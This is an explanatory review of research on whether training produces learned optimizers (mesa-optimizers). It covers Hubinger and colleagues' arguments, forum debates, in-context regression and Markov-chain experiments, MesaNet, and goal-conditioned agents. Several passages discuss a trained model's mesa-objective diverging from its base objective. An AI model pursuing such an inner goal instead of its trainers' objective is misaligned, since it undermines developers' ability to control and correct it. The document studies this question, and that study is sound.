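Computation on the spot does help a model predict some kinds of text, including chess games, proofs, puzzles and computer code. If varied text favors learned optimizers for the reason given in the formula, most of the pressure toward them should come from passages like these. The strength of that pressure would depend on how much of the dataset these passages make up, which developers can increase. The design of transformers also limits x. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of search steps before making each prediction.

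The formula is therefore a weak reason to expect pretraining on text to produce learned optimizers. It is more persuasive for an agent that must keep solving new mazes, which is closer to the reinforcement learning that Hubinger and colleagues mainly had in mind.

### Search as a compressed policy

Hubinger and colleagues gave a second reason to expect learned optimizers, which does not depend on spreading tuning over many instances. Training tends to favor simpler models, partly because a network of limited size has to fit everything it learns into its weights. A search procedure can be a very compact way to store a complicated policy.

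They illustrated this with a single maze. If the maze is long enough, a list of every turn takes more space than a program that can solve any maze. Training with a strong enough preference for short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver, even if the model saw only one maze. This argument doesn't depend on varied objectives or, in the extreme case, on variety of any kind.

Variety helps the compression argument most when the instances differ in detail but share high-level features. Chess has a vast number of positions, but one strategy, looking ahead with the help of rules of thumb, works in all of them. The formula assumes that instances have nothing in common, but both arguments can apply to chess if the best moves in different positions have little in common while the method for finding them is the same. By contrast, a network that has to learn random labels for a set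 of images gains nothing from compression, because there is no pattern to exploit.

For text, compression seems a better argument than the formula, because shared structure now counts in favor of search. But a preference for simplicity favors general procedures, and only some of these are searches. Grammar, for example, is also a compressed description of many sentences, and a model that learns to conjugate regular verbs replaces thousands of stored forms with one rule.

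Hubinger and colleagues listed several conditions that would weaken this pressure. Search takes many steps, so a penalty on running time would favor working out the answers during training and storing them as rules of thumb. They also noted that evolution shapes the brain only through DNA, which can carry limited information, so the brain's description has to be compact. Gradient descent sets every weight of a network directly and has no such constraint. The human case may therefore make learned optimizers look more likely than they are.

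The two arguments have different implications for preventing learned optimizers. Since diverse environments seemed to make them more likely, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that developers might build many narrow AI services instead of one general system. This should help if the formula is right. If compression is the main cause, a narrow service with a complicated enough task could still be a learned optimizer. They also raised the possibility that a model might acquire mechanisms for optimization by learning to predict people, which depends more on who wrote the text than on how varied it is.

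### Whether rules of thumb are enough

The longest exchange under the post was about chess. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that a network trained to play chess well without any hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. A reader disagreed. Given enough capacity and training, this reader expected "a very large bundle of learned heuristics" to play well. (Heuristics are rules of thumb.)

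The reader also doubted that the success of search in board games would carry over to other tasks. Search requires knowing which options are available, what each would lead to and how good the results would be. DeepMind's AlphaZero, the best-known program of this kind, was given the rules of each game, so it could predict the result of any move exactly. The developers of AI systems for the video games Dota and StarCraft relied mostly on training instead. The reader admitted that those networks might contain a learned search that nobody had been able to detect.

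One author replied that AlphaZero's network, with the tree search switched off, played at roughly International Master level, which is very good but not superhuman. The author suspected that the network was already doing some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program. On this view, heuristics do fairly well in a diverse environment, and adding search does better. The reader thought heuristics could reach any level of performance, and predicted that a network that searched would stop searching if someone made it larger and trained it the same way.

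This prediction follows from the compression argument, since a larger network has less need to save space. But Hubinger and colleagues also expected greater capacity to make it possible for training to find learned optimizers. Greater capacity could therefore make learned optimizers either more or less likely, and the theory doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

Another commenter offered a game at which heuristics seem useless. It starts from a string of characters. On each of ten turns a player adds "A" or "B", and a standard function called SHA-256 then scrambles the result. The first player wins if the final string, written in binary, begins with 1. In a solo version with a random starting string, there are 1,024 ways to play, and about half of them win. A player who tries the possibilities will almost certainly find a winning one. Relying on experience should work no better than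 chance, because the scrambling destroys any pattern, so s in the revised formula is zero.

The defender of heuristics accepted the example and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but said they did not yet know how to define these. This leaves most of the original disagreement unresolved. Instances with nothing in common do favor search, but getting them required a game designed around a scrambling function. Ordinary text has far more patterns.

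Another participant described a child learning logic puzzles. At first she used trial and error, backtracking when she got stuck. With practice she recognized solutions earlier, sometimes as soon as she saw the puzzle, but she went back to trial and error when the levels became harder. A trained model could similarly combine recognition and search, using search only for what it has not yet learned to recognize.

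The reader who defended heuristics also questioned whether a capable model would divide neatly into a goal and the skills for pursuing it. People often don't divide this way, and someone who wants a family may later decide to devote their life to public service instead. A model like this could have broad abilities without any single mesa-objective, so Hubinger and colleagues' question of whether the mesa-objective matches the base objective would have no clear answer. The reader thought such models might be either more or less dangerous than the ones in the paper.

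Some researchers expected varied training to produce learned optimizers for a different reason. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reported that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put the chance of a mesa-optimizer at about 70 percent if artificial general intelligence arrives soon and through essentially current techniques. In his scenario, developers train a system on a huge variety of tasks, and because gradient descent is simple and inefficient, sophisticated learning has to happen inside the trained model, much as evolution produced humans who learn.

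Shah's reasoning depends less on whether the tasks are distinct. It does assume that gradient descent can find the inner learner efficiently enough, and a method that is inefficient at learning the tasks might struggle with that too. The reasoning also concerns a system that learns well, and such a system need not use search.

### Lookahead in a next-token predictor

Hubinger and colleagues wrote mainly about reinforcement learning, but nothing in the formula restricts it to agents that earn rewards. A commenter on the post pointed out that a predictor trained on sufficiently diverse data could also become a learned optimizer, and worried that AI researchers would overlook this because it seems counterintuitive. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies suggesting that next-token training produces a mesa-optimizer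 that carries out in-context learning.

In September 2020, a few months after GPT-3 appeared, an online debate took up a more specific version of the idea. Its opening post argued that a language model could lower its loss by looking ahead. The example was a poem about cheese in which the most obvious last word of one line is "orange". Hardly anything rhymes with "orange", so a poet would more likely have chosen a word such as "marigold". A model could work this out by trying several continuations and checking which ones the poem could easily continue from. Text-generation programs sometimes do this outside the model with beam search, which extends a few of the most probable continuations word by word and discards the rest. The post suggested that training would push the network to do something similar internally, and that the network might then reuse this ability to plan in other contexts.

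Skeptics replied that an optimal predictor's probabilities already reflect anything it could learn by looking ahead. Suppose that after "She handed me", the text continues with "an apple" 30 percent of the time and "a pear" 70 percent of the time. The right probability for "an" is 0.3. A model can compute this by weighting both continuations correctly, but it can also just learn how often "an" follows these words. In general, the probability of a next token is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations that begin with it.

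The reply is correct about ideal predictors, but real models are not ideal. The post's defender answered that the question was which computations training would favor in a model that still makes mistakes. A network might look ahead to arrive at 0.3 in a context it has never seen. The opening post had conceded that a network might more easily learn a heuristic about which words are hard to rhyme.

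Another skeptic doubted that lookahead would help often enough to justify the parameters it would use. The skeptic argued that a chess player can find good moves by calculation, but authors write partly to tell readers things they could not have guessed, so any forecast of a text soon goes wrong. In the post itself, the skeptic pointed out, an ellipsis token appeared where "orange" should have been.

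Rofin and colleagues conclude that look-ahead in Gemma 2 arises mainly without planning, which gives the skeptics some support. A network can carry information that will be useful later without comparing possible futures and choosing among them, and only that comparison and choice would make it a learned optimizer.

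## Experiments with one loss and many small tasks

It is hard to tell from language models whether varied tasks under one loss are enough to produce a learning procedure inside a network, because nobody can count the tasks in web text or work out what an ideal predictor of it would predict. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers on artificial tasks, such as fitting a line to a few points. They keep the loss fixed, choose exactly how many tasks the training data contains, and compare the network with the best possible predictors.

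### Regression problems as tasks

Most of this work builds on an experiment in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The transformer read a sequence of up to 16 examples, each pairing an input x (also eight numbers) with a target y. The researchers calculated y by multiplying each number in w by the matching number in x, summing the results, and adding random noise. The transformer had to predict each target from the examples before it. It could do this well only by estimating w, which changed from one sequence to the next.

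The loss was the squared error of the predictions. This is close to the log loss, because when a model predicts a number with a bell curve of fixed width, its log loss is a constant plus a multiple of its squared error.

Before training, the researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks at random. They trained the transformer on fresh examples from these tasks each time, then tested it on tasks it had never seen. They compared it with two predictors, each optimal under a different assumption.

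One predictor assumes that w is always one of the M training tasks. It averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

estimate of w = Σ (weight of task i) × wᵢ, where the weight is proportional to exp(−(task i's total squared error on the examples)/2σ²)

Later work calls this the memorizing predictor. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that here amounts to assuming that w could be anything, with small numbers likelier than large ones:

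estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs seen so far, y contains their targets, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose that each task is a single number, the slope of a line, that the only training tasks are slopes of 0.5 and 1, and that σ² is 0.25, as in the experiment. The context contains the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on a line with a slope of 2, so the correct prediction at x = 3 is 6. The memorizing predictor puts nearly all its weight on a slope of 1, the training slope closest to 2, and predicts 3. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 10/5.25, or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7.

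No predictor can have a lower average loss on the training tasks than the memorizing one. A network that only minimized its training loss would therefore end up making the same predictions as the memorizing predictor, however many tasks there were.

### How many tasks it took

The main model had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 training tasks, it closely matched the memorizing predictor, doing very well on the tasks it had trained on and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved toward those of ridge regression, and at 32,768 tasks it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression. Its loss on the training tasks was then higher than the memorizing predictor's.

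To test whether the model had simply not finished memorizing, Raventós and colleagues trained it on more examples of the same tasks. With fewer than about 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra training made the model more specialized in those tasks, but above a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, it made the model more like ridge regression. A smaller, four-layer model had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, which did not change when the researchers trained the model four times as long.

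Two results count against the idea that the model solved new tasks by matching them to similar training tasks, which would be possible if the training tasks were dense enough to include a near neighbor of almost any new one. First, the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the length of w, but the threshold only doubled each time the length doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks at 8 numbers to 2¹⁶ at 32. Second, the researchers built a blurred version of the memorizing predictor that allowed for tasks near the ones it knew. Even with the amount of blurring that worked best on new tasks, it did worse than the transformer.

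Unlike the GPT-2 team, these researchers varied the number of training tasks while holding the amount of data constant. The network could learn new tasks only when the number of training tasks was above a threshold. Below that threshold, more data made the network worse at new tasks.

### Coverage as well as number

Raventós and colleagues drew their training and test tasks from the same distribution, so they never tested the model on a new kind of task. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left part of the space of tasks out of training. Each of their tasks was also a hidden list of numbers, usually ten, but the list was always a vector of length one, so each task was a point on the surface of a sphere. All the training tasks lay within a chosen angle of one pole, with 180 degrees covering the whole sphere.

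When the training tasks extended less than about 120 degrees from the pole, the transformer handled new tasks inside that region but failed outside it. When they extended farther, it did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisy examples, this change occurred at about 135 degrees. An ideal predictor for the training region would never infer a task outside it, so this network too had learned something more general than its training loss required.

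But the untouched region was fairly small. A cap that reaches 120 degrees from the pole covers 75 percent of a three-dimensional sphere and about 94 percent of a ten-dimensional one. The switch happened near 120 degrees in both, so the angle seems to matter more than the share of the surface covered.

Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models, varying both the angle and the number of tasks (from 4 to 2,048). With too few tasks, the models failed on new ones even inside the training region. With many tasks from a narrow region, they learned new tasks only within that region. They needed many tasks spread over a wide region to do well everywhere. The number of tasks is therefore a poor measure of their variety, which matters for any claim that web text contains millions of tasks.

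Specializing also has benefits. Given only a few examples, the narrowly trained models beat ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, because their training had already narrowed the range of likely answers. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically, for a simplified transformer, that training on more tasks can increase the error on test tasks that differ enough from the training ones.

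All the tasks in the main experiment were linear. Goddard and colleagues found similar switches for a classification task and for simple nonlinear functions, but each network only had to generalize to more tasks of the type it had trained on. They cite other experiments in which transformers mostly failed when tested on a different kind of relation between inputs and answers.

### Fit against complexity

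These networks repeatedly settled on a predictor with a higher training loss than one they could have learned. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off. They describe a network's output as a blend of two predictions, with a share p for the memorizing predictor and 1 − p for a generalizing one, such as ridge regression:

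ln(p/(1 − p)) = γ × t^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The first term on the right measures fit. ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks, and t is the number of training steps, so the advantage has more weight as training goes on. The second term measures complexity. K_M and K_G are the sizes of the two predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

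Adding tasks favors the generalizing predictor in two ways. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so K_M grows while K_G stays the same. A large enough set also resembles the whole distribution, so knowing exactly which tasks are in it helps less and ΔL shrinks.

Wurgaft and colleagues found that the formula worked well on regression, on a classification task, and on a game in which the network sees balls drawn from one of many urns and predicts the next ball. They fitted only the three constants, using 11 training runs, and never looked at the networks' weights. In regression, the formula accounted on average for 97 percent of the variation in the networks' predictions. However, they assumed that a predictor's compressed size is a good guide to how hard it is for a transformer to implement, and they tested the formula only on tasks from the training set.

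It also implies that the ability to learn new tasks can be temporary. The simpler predictor has the advantage early in training, but the better-fitting one can overtake it later. With moderate numbers of tasks, the networks did first generalize and then memorize. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift toward memorizing even with many tasks, which contradicts the earlier finding that more training only brings such networks closer to ridge regression. They add that with enough tasks, the switch might never happen.

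This trade-off is much closer to the compression argument for learned optimizers than to Hubinger and colleagues' formula. Their formula assumes that the instances have nothing in common, but these regression tasks are all linear, and a general method works because it exploits that. Wider networks also memorized more, presumably because they had less need to save space. The defender of heuristics in the debate about chess had predicted this effect of capacity.

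### Two ways of using the context

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (April 2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy examined what happens inside a network on each side of the switch. Each task was a Markov chain, a system that moves among states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities. They trained a two-layer transformer with log loss to predict the next state in sequences, each drawn from one of K chains.

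When the network generalized, it used a circuit called an induction head. The first layer tags each state with the state before it. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and looks up which states followed them. If state C has appeared ten times, followed eight times by A and twice by B, the network gives A a probability of about 80 percent. This works for any chain, including ones that were not in its training data.

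When the network memorized the chains, it used a circuit that the researchers call a task recognition head. The head averages information about all the neighboring pairs in the sequence into a "task vector", a list of numbers that identifies the chain. A later layer uses this vector to retrieve that chain's probabilities from the weights. When the researchers took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another, the network predicted according to the first chain's probabilities.

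Two thresholds separated these behaviors:

- Below about 94 chains, the network memorized before an induction head could form.
- Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, the induction head formed first, but the network eventually switched to memorizing.
- Above about 7,000 chains, the network should generalize permanently, because it lacks the capacity to store and retrieve so many tables.

Gibson and colleagues tested the idea that the lower threshold depends on a race between the circuits. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorization by telling the network which chain it was reading raised it about tenfold. They could not observe the upper threshold directly, so they estimated it from how the delay before memorization lengthened as they added chains. A second method gave an estimate of about 5,000.

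Two thresholds may help explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether generalization lasts. Generalization should be temporary if a network has room for all its tasks but learns the general method first, and should last if the network doesn't have room for them all.

Training with one fixed loss on enough varied mappings can produce a learning procedure that no programmer wrote. But an induction head finds matches and averages what followed them. It doesn't search through options, so it isn't an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

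### Gradient descent inside the network

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) make the stronger claim that the procedure is itself a form of training. In the abstract of *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, they say that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". On their account, the network uses the examples in its context as a small training set, forms a loss from them and reduces it by gradient descent, while its own weights stay fixed.

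The argument starts from an equivalence. Suppose that a linear model predicts y as W × x, and that its loss on N examples is the average of ½(Wx − y)². If W starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then:

(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

After one step of gradient descent from zero, a linear model's prediction is a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, can compute the same sum without softmax, which normally rescales the weights. With the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.3, one step of gradient descent moves the slope from 0 to 1.5 and predicts 4.5 when x is 3. An attention layer can get 4.5 directly, as 0.15 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3), where 0.15 is the step size divided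 by the number of points, without storing a slope.

The researchers trained a one-layer network of this kind on regression problems. Its predictions, and how they changed with the input, matched those of one step of gradient descent almost perfectly. Networks with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. The researchers matched these deeper networks with a modified version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps.

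A follow-up paper moved closer to language modeling. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained networks to predict the next observation in sequences from simulated physical systems. They proposed that the network fits a matrix Φ to the observations s₁, s₂, … in its context by reducing this inner loss:

Σ ½‖sₖ₊₁ − Φsₖ‖²

For this to work, each position needs access to the previous observation as well as its own. The researchers found that the first layer had learned to supply both, which supports their account but also fits others, since an induction head needs the same information.

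### How strong is the evidence?

In a detailed post on an online forum for alignment researchers, a critic praised the mathematics of the 2022 paper but questioned how much it showed. A single layer without softmax can compute only a narrow range of functions, including one step of gradient descent on a linear model, so a close match is less surprising than it sounds. The critic also objected that plain gradient descent did not match the behavior of deeper networks, and that the researchers had apparently devised a variant, with an adjustable parameter, that did. The match was also weaker with softmax, which ordinary transformers use.

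The result is still informative despite the first objection, because training had to find the right weights among the many that the layer could have had. But identical predictions don't prove that two systems run the same algorithm, and researchers disagree about which one transformers run. Goddard and colleagues cite work arguing that transformers must use more sophisticated methods that also account for the curvature of the loss. Zheng and colleagues proved that next-token training leads a one-layer network to plain gradient descent if the data meets a certain condition, but generally not otherwise. The 2022 paper describes its findings as probably only a partial explanation of a complex process.

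### Adapting without searching

Alignment researchers debated what in-context learning implies soon after GPT-3 appeared. One participant distinguished systems that search through options from systems that only adjust to what they observe. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees by following a simple rule, without comparing possible actions. Improvement over the course of a prompt shows that a network adapts, but not that it searches.

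The participant illustrated this with a weather predictor whose weights are fixed. If rain tends to last for several days, a good predictor forecasts more rain after one wet day. This looks like learning from a single example, but the predictor is only using a regularity it had already learned. If the regularities themselves keep changing, so that wet and dry days sometimes alternate and sometimes follow a longer cycle, a predictor that handles all these patterns behaves much like a general learner. At some point, one general procedure may be easier to learn than every separate pattern.

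The regression experiments make this blurry distinction measurable, since the memorizing predictor recognizes a known task and ridge regression learns a new one. They don't show whether the network searches. The formula for ridge regression gives the best fit directly, without trying any others. Gradient descent is closer to a search, because it improves a candidate step by step according to a criterion. But a single attention layer takes only one step and never evaluates any candidate. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post on the search-based definition, says it is very hard to tell whether most networks fit that definition.

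If deeper transformers do take several such steps, it would be reasonable to call them modest learned optimizers. They search through possible fits to the data in the context, whereas Hubinger and colleagues were mainly worried about systems that search through plans or actions.

### An optimizer built in by hand

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, put an optimizer into a language model deliberately. At every token, each of its "Mesa" layers finds the linear map that best links two sets of vectors computed from the context, with a penalty for large weights. It uses the conjugate gradient method, a standard procedure that improves an answer in steps and can stop once the remaining error is small enough. Some passages therefore take more computation than others.

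The researchers trained versions of MesaNet with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text. At all three sizes, MesaNet predicted held-out text better than a transformer with the same basic design, and better than several efficient alternatives to transformers. It was worse than transformers at recalling details from earlier in the context.

MesaNet contains an optimizer, but its designers wrote both the search and the criterion. Training determined only which vectors the search would work on. The model's success shows that solving a small fitting problem at each token helps to predict text, but not that training would produce such a solver in a network that started without one. The 2023 paper had suggested a Mesa layer as an indirect test, on the grounds that if transformers already approximate this optimization, a layer that does it exactly should improve them.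 An improvement fits that hypothesis, but an exact solver could also help a network that had no approximate one.

### What the inner criterion measures

Suppose that the strongest reading of these experiments is right, and that the networks do optimize something. The inner criteria are then very similar to the outer losses:

| Network | Outer loss | Proposed inner criterion | Source of the inner criterion |
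|---|---|---|---|
| Regression transformers | Squared error on a new target | Squared error on the examples in the context | Training |
| Transformers predicting simulated systems | Squared error on the next observation | Squared error on the observations so far | Training |
| MesaNet | Log loss on the next token | Squared error in linking vectors computed from the context | The designers |

In the first two cases, the network reduces its error on the examples it is given because this helps it predict the next one. The inner and outer criteria diverge if the examples are a poor guide to what follows. For instance, a network that fits a line to mistaken examples will continue the mistake with high confidence. Its aim is still to predict what follows, but it does so badly.

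The switch from memorizing to generalizing didn't change the criterion either. Both predictors minimize expected squared error, but over different sets of possible tasks. In these experiments, adding varied tasks changed the set the network's predictions were based on and the algorithm it used to make them, while the objective remained accurate prediction.

The design of the experiments made this outcome likely. The data were inputs and targets, the network's outputs had no effect on what came next, and the researchers compared the networks only with other predictors. These tasks also offered no substitute for accuracy, whereas in the maze example the color red was a substitute for doors. The results show that one loss and many tasks can produce a learned procedure without a new objective, but they don't rule out that richer data could produce a new objective.

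### From toy tasks to web text

Some of this probably carries over to language models. Researchers first identified induction heads in language models. Gibson and colleagues note that others had proposed task vectors to explain in-context learning in these models, though nobody had found a circuit that implements them. The trade-off between fit and complexity doesn't depend on regression, so we should expect it wherever a network can either store many answers or learn one method that produces them.

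The thresholds don't carry over to language models, partly because nobody can count the tasks in text. Raventós and colleagues also trained their networks on every task equally often, whereas some tasks in text are thousands of times as common as others. Exact theory is even further from language models. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, November 2026) works out precisely how in-context regression develops during training, but for a single attention layer without softmax.

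Language model prompts also differ from regression prompts. The forum critic pointed out that a regression prompt contains everything the network needs and leaves no doubt about the task. A prompt that lists countries with their capitals mostly indicates which kind of question to answer, and the answer has to come from the weights. For prompts like this, recognizing the task and recalling the answer is the right strategy, however varied the training text was.

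Text may contain too few versions of a task to favor a general method, even where one would help. GPT-4's failure on the rarer shift ciphers resembles that of a network trained on fewer task versions than the threshold. Only 25 shifts exist, so storing the common ones takes little capacity, and failing on the rare ones hardly raises the log loss.

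## What training on many explicit goals adds

In the small-task experiments, variety changed how the networks made predictions, but the criterion was always accuracy. People who train agents often give one network many explicit goals instead, such as going to any room in a building. Different goals rank the same outcomes differently, so the objectives themselves vary. Two arguments rely on this kind of variety. One is a prediction that a trained system will contain a general search procedure, and the other is a proof that a capable agent has a model of its environment. Neither depends on how many losses or rewards the trainer writes down, because anyone can rewrite many rewards as one.

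### One reward with the goal as an input

Suppose a trainer wants a robot to go to the kitchen on some days and to the garage on others. The kitchen goal pays a reward of 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, and the garage goal pays 1 only in the garage. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) defines a separate reward function of this sort for each goal g, written r_g(state, action). *Mapping State Space using Landmarks for Universal Goal Reaching* (2019) defines a single function that takes the goal as a further input. Both give the same numbers:

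r(state, action, goal) = r_goal(state, action)

The environment picks a goal at the start of each episode (one attempt from start to finish), and the agent can see it throughout. *Evolutionary Stochastic Policy Distillation* (2020) makes the goal part of the state itself. If T(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s, then:

T′((s, g), a) = (T(s, a), g)

The state includes both the robot's position and its goal, which stays fixed as the robot moves. Being in the garage with orders to reach the kitchen is therefore a different state from being in the garage with orders to stay there, and the trainer has one ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one reward function.

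*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier system called HORDE, which learned a separate value function for each goal to estimate how much reward the agent could expect from a given state. In 2015, another group replaced these functions with one network that takes the goal as an input. What the network learned about one goal helped with others, including goals it had never trained on.

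We can split one training criterion into several as easily as we can merge several into one. For example, we can write the log loss as a weighted sum of task losses. We can also express it as a reward, with the context as the state, the model's probabilities as the action, and the log of the probability assigned to the actual token as the reward. To see how training on many goals differs from pretraining, we therefore have to compare what the criteria measure rather than count them.

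### Scoring consequences and scoring agreement

The robot's reward depends on where its own actions take it. In pretraining, a model's predictions don't change the text that follows, so they have no consequences to score. The log loss depends only on how much probability the model gave to each token that somebody had already written.

In the chess example, log loss favored the model that gave blunders their usual frequency, and the reward favored the model that made fewer of them. The two criteria also treat untried actions differently. If a courier has never tried a certain shortcut, any probability a model gives to it raises the model's log loss on his records, but a reward for arriving quickly will favor the shortcut once the model finds it.

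The two kinds of training also put the model in different situations. An agent that turns left into a dead end has to get out of it. In pretraining, the model makes its next prediction from wherever the courier actually went, so it may learn how he recovered from his mistakes, but it doesn't practice recovering from its own.

With explicit goals, a trainer can also score one outcome in several ways. A robot sent to the kitchen that ends up in the garage has failed, but the same trip counts as a success if the goal is changed to reaching the garage. *Autotelic Agents* describes a popular training method that relabels old attempts this way, so an agent can learn much more from each one. Next-token prediction has no second goal against which to score the same outcome.

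### One search procedure for many goals

Hubinger and colleagues' arguments for learned optimizers concern many situations with one criterion of success. In johnswentworth's LessWrong post *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), the goals vary too. Its main example is a man called Benito, whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. People can take on almost any goal and work out how to pursue it. The post calls the planning form of this ability general-purpose search, which it defines as a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it.

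Such a process is retargetable, meaning that the same procedure works for different goals. For example, a route planner can plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle by first finding a route to Sacramento, a subgoal it can solve by running itself with a new destination. A procedure that could only find routes to Seattle couldn't do that step. According to johnswentworth, training favors compact solutions, and one retargetable search takes less space than a separate procedure for every goal and subgoal.

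The trainer doesn't have to supply all the goals in this argument. A system trained only to reach Seattle would still have a use for routes to intermediate stops such as Sacramento. Training on many explicit goals should add to the pressure, because the system then needs routes to many final destinations as well as many intermediate ones. But a single goal that breaks down into enough steps could have a similar effect.

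Search also has to be practical, and trying complete plans at random rarely is. People planning a trip to the grocery store usually start with the tightest constraint. If their calendar is nearly full and there are a dozen stores around, they choose a time first and then a store near where they will be. Ignoring most of the constraints at first can produce useful rules of thumb in other problems too. For example, the shortest path through a maze without walls is a straight line, so a solver can use the straight-line distance to the exit to decide which corridors of the real maze to explore first.

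johnswentworth observes that these rules of thumb depend on the environment much more than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with most road trips, wherever they begin and end. This bears on the dispute about Hubinger and colleagues' formula, in which a commenter said that an efficient search has to exploit knowledge of the particular problem. If johnswentworth is right, a new goal in a familiar environment requires little new knowledge, while a new environment may require a lot. Many goals in one environment would then favor search more strongly than the same number of unrelated environments.

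### Objections to the search argument

Commenters on the post disagreed about whether training favors compact solutions, and they did not settle the question. johnswentworth had argued that a solution needing fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, which makes training more likely to find it. Ivan Vendrov replied that common training methods favor small weights, which isn't the same as favoring short descriptions. He added that if most parameters were free, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance fell sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq answered that a solution with half its directions free would already be very easy to find, and that the free directions may not correspond to individual parameters that could be deleted.

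Vendrov also pointed out that a search that runs itself on subproblems needs a network that can feed results back through the same circuits, which a transformer can't do within a single prediction. Reasoning models partly get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. Despite these objections, the post made Vendrov think it considerably more likely that trained systems contain search algorithms.

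A third objection, from Oliver Sourbut, is that johnswentworth's definition seems to include fitting a line to data by inverting a matrix, as ridge regression does, even though that method compares no candidates. Sourbut would reserve "search" for processes that propose options and weigh them, which is closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. Because johnswentworth's definition depends only on inputs and outputs, a trained system could satisfy it without being a learned optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

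*Searching for Search* complains more broadly that "we don't even know what 'search' is", and that researchers have very little idea what kinds of algorithms to expect neural networks to learn. The evidence in johnswentworth's post comes from people and hand-written algorithms. It makes it plausible that training could find retargetable search, but it includes no case in which training has done so.

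### A theorem about agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related claim, that an agent that is good enough at many multi-step goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. This world model estimates the probability of each possible next state, for every state and action.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then immediately turning on the dishwasher. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in it. A goal can also offer alternatives, so a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the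 fault.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it only has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × chance that the best possible agent succeeds

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve some goal 60 percent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 54 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then estimate each probability P with limited error:

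|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and about 0.02 at depth 1,001. For a rare event with a P of 0.001, however, the limit at depth 101 is about 0.005, or five times P, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about that event.

### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 percent of pushes, and an observer wants to infer this rate from the agent's behavior. The observer picks a number k and gives the agent two ways to succeed. The agent can press a green button, and then the door must open at most k times in 10 pushes, or it can press a red button, and then the door must open more than k times.

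If k is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35 percent, so a perfect agent presses red. If k is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62 percent, so it presses green. The observer sees the agent switch at 7 and estimates P as (7 − ½)/10, or 0.65. With 100 pushes, the agent switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, which is why δ appears in the error limit.

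The proof needs goals that rank the same results in opposite ways, as "at most k" and "more than k" do. If an agent had only one fixed goal, the same behavior could be perfect for many values of P, so we could not infer the correct value from it. But the proof applies to any agent that is competent at these goals, however it was trained. The trainer could have written a hundred rewards or one reward with the goal as an input.

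The theorem does not cover agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose that two levers open a door with equal probability, and that the agent wants the door open right away. Pulling either lever is optimal, whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for every one-step goal without its choices putting any limits on what the probabilities could be.

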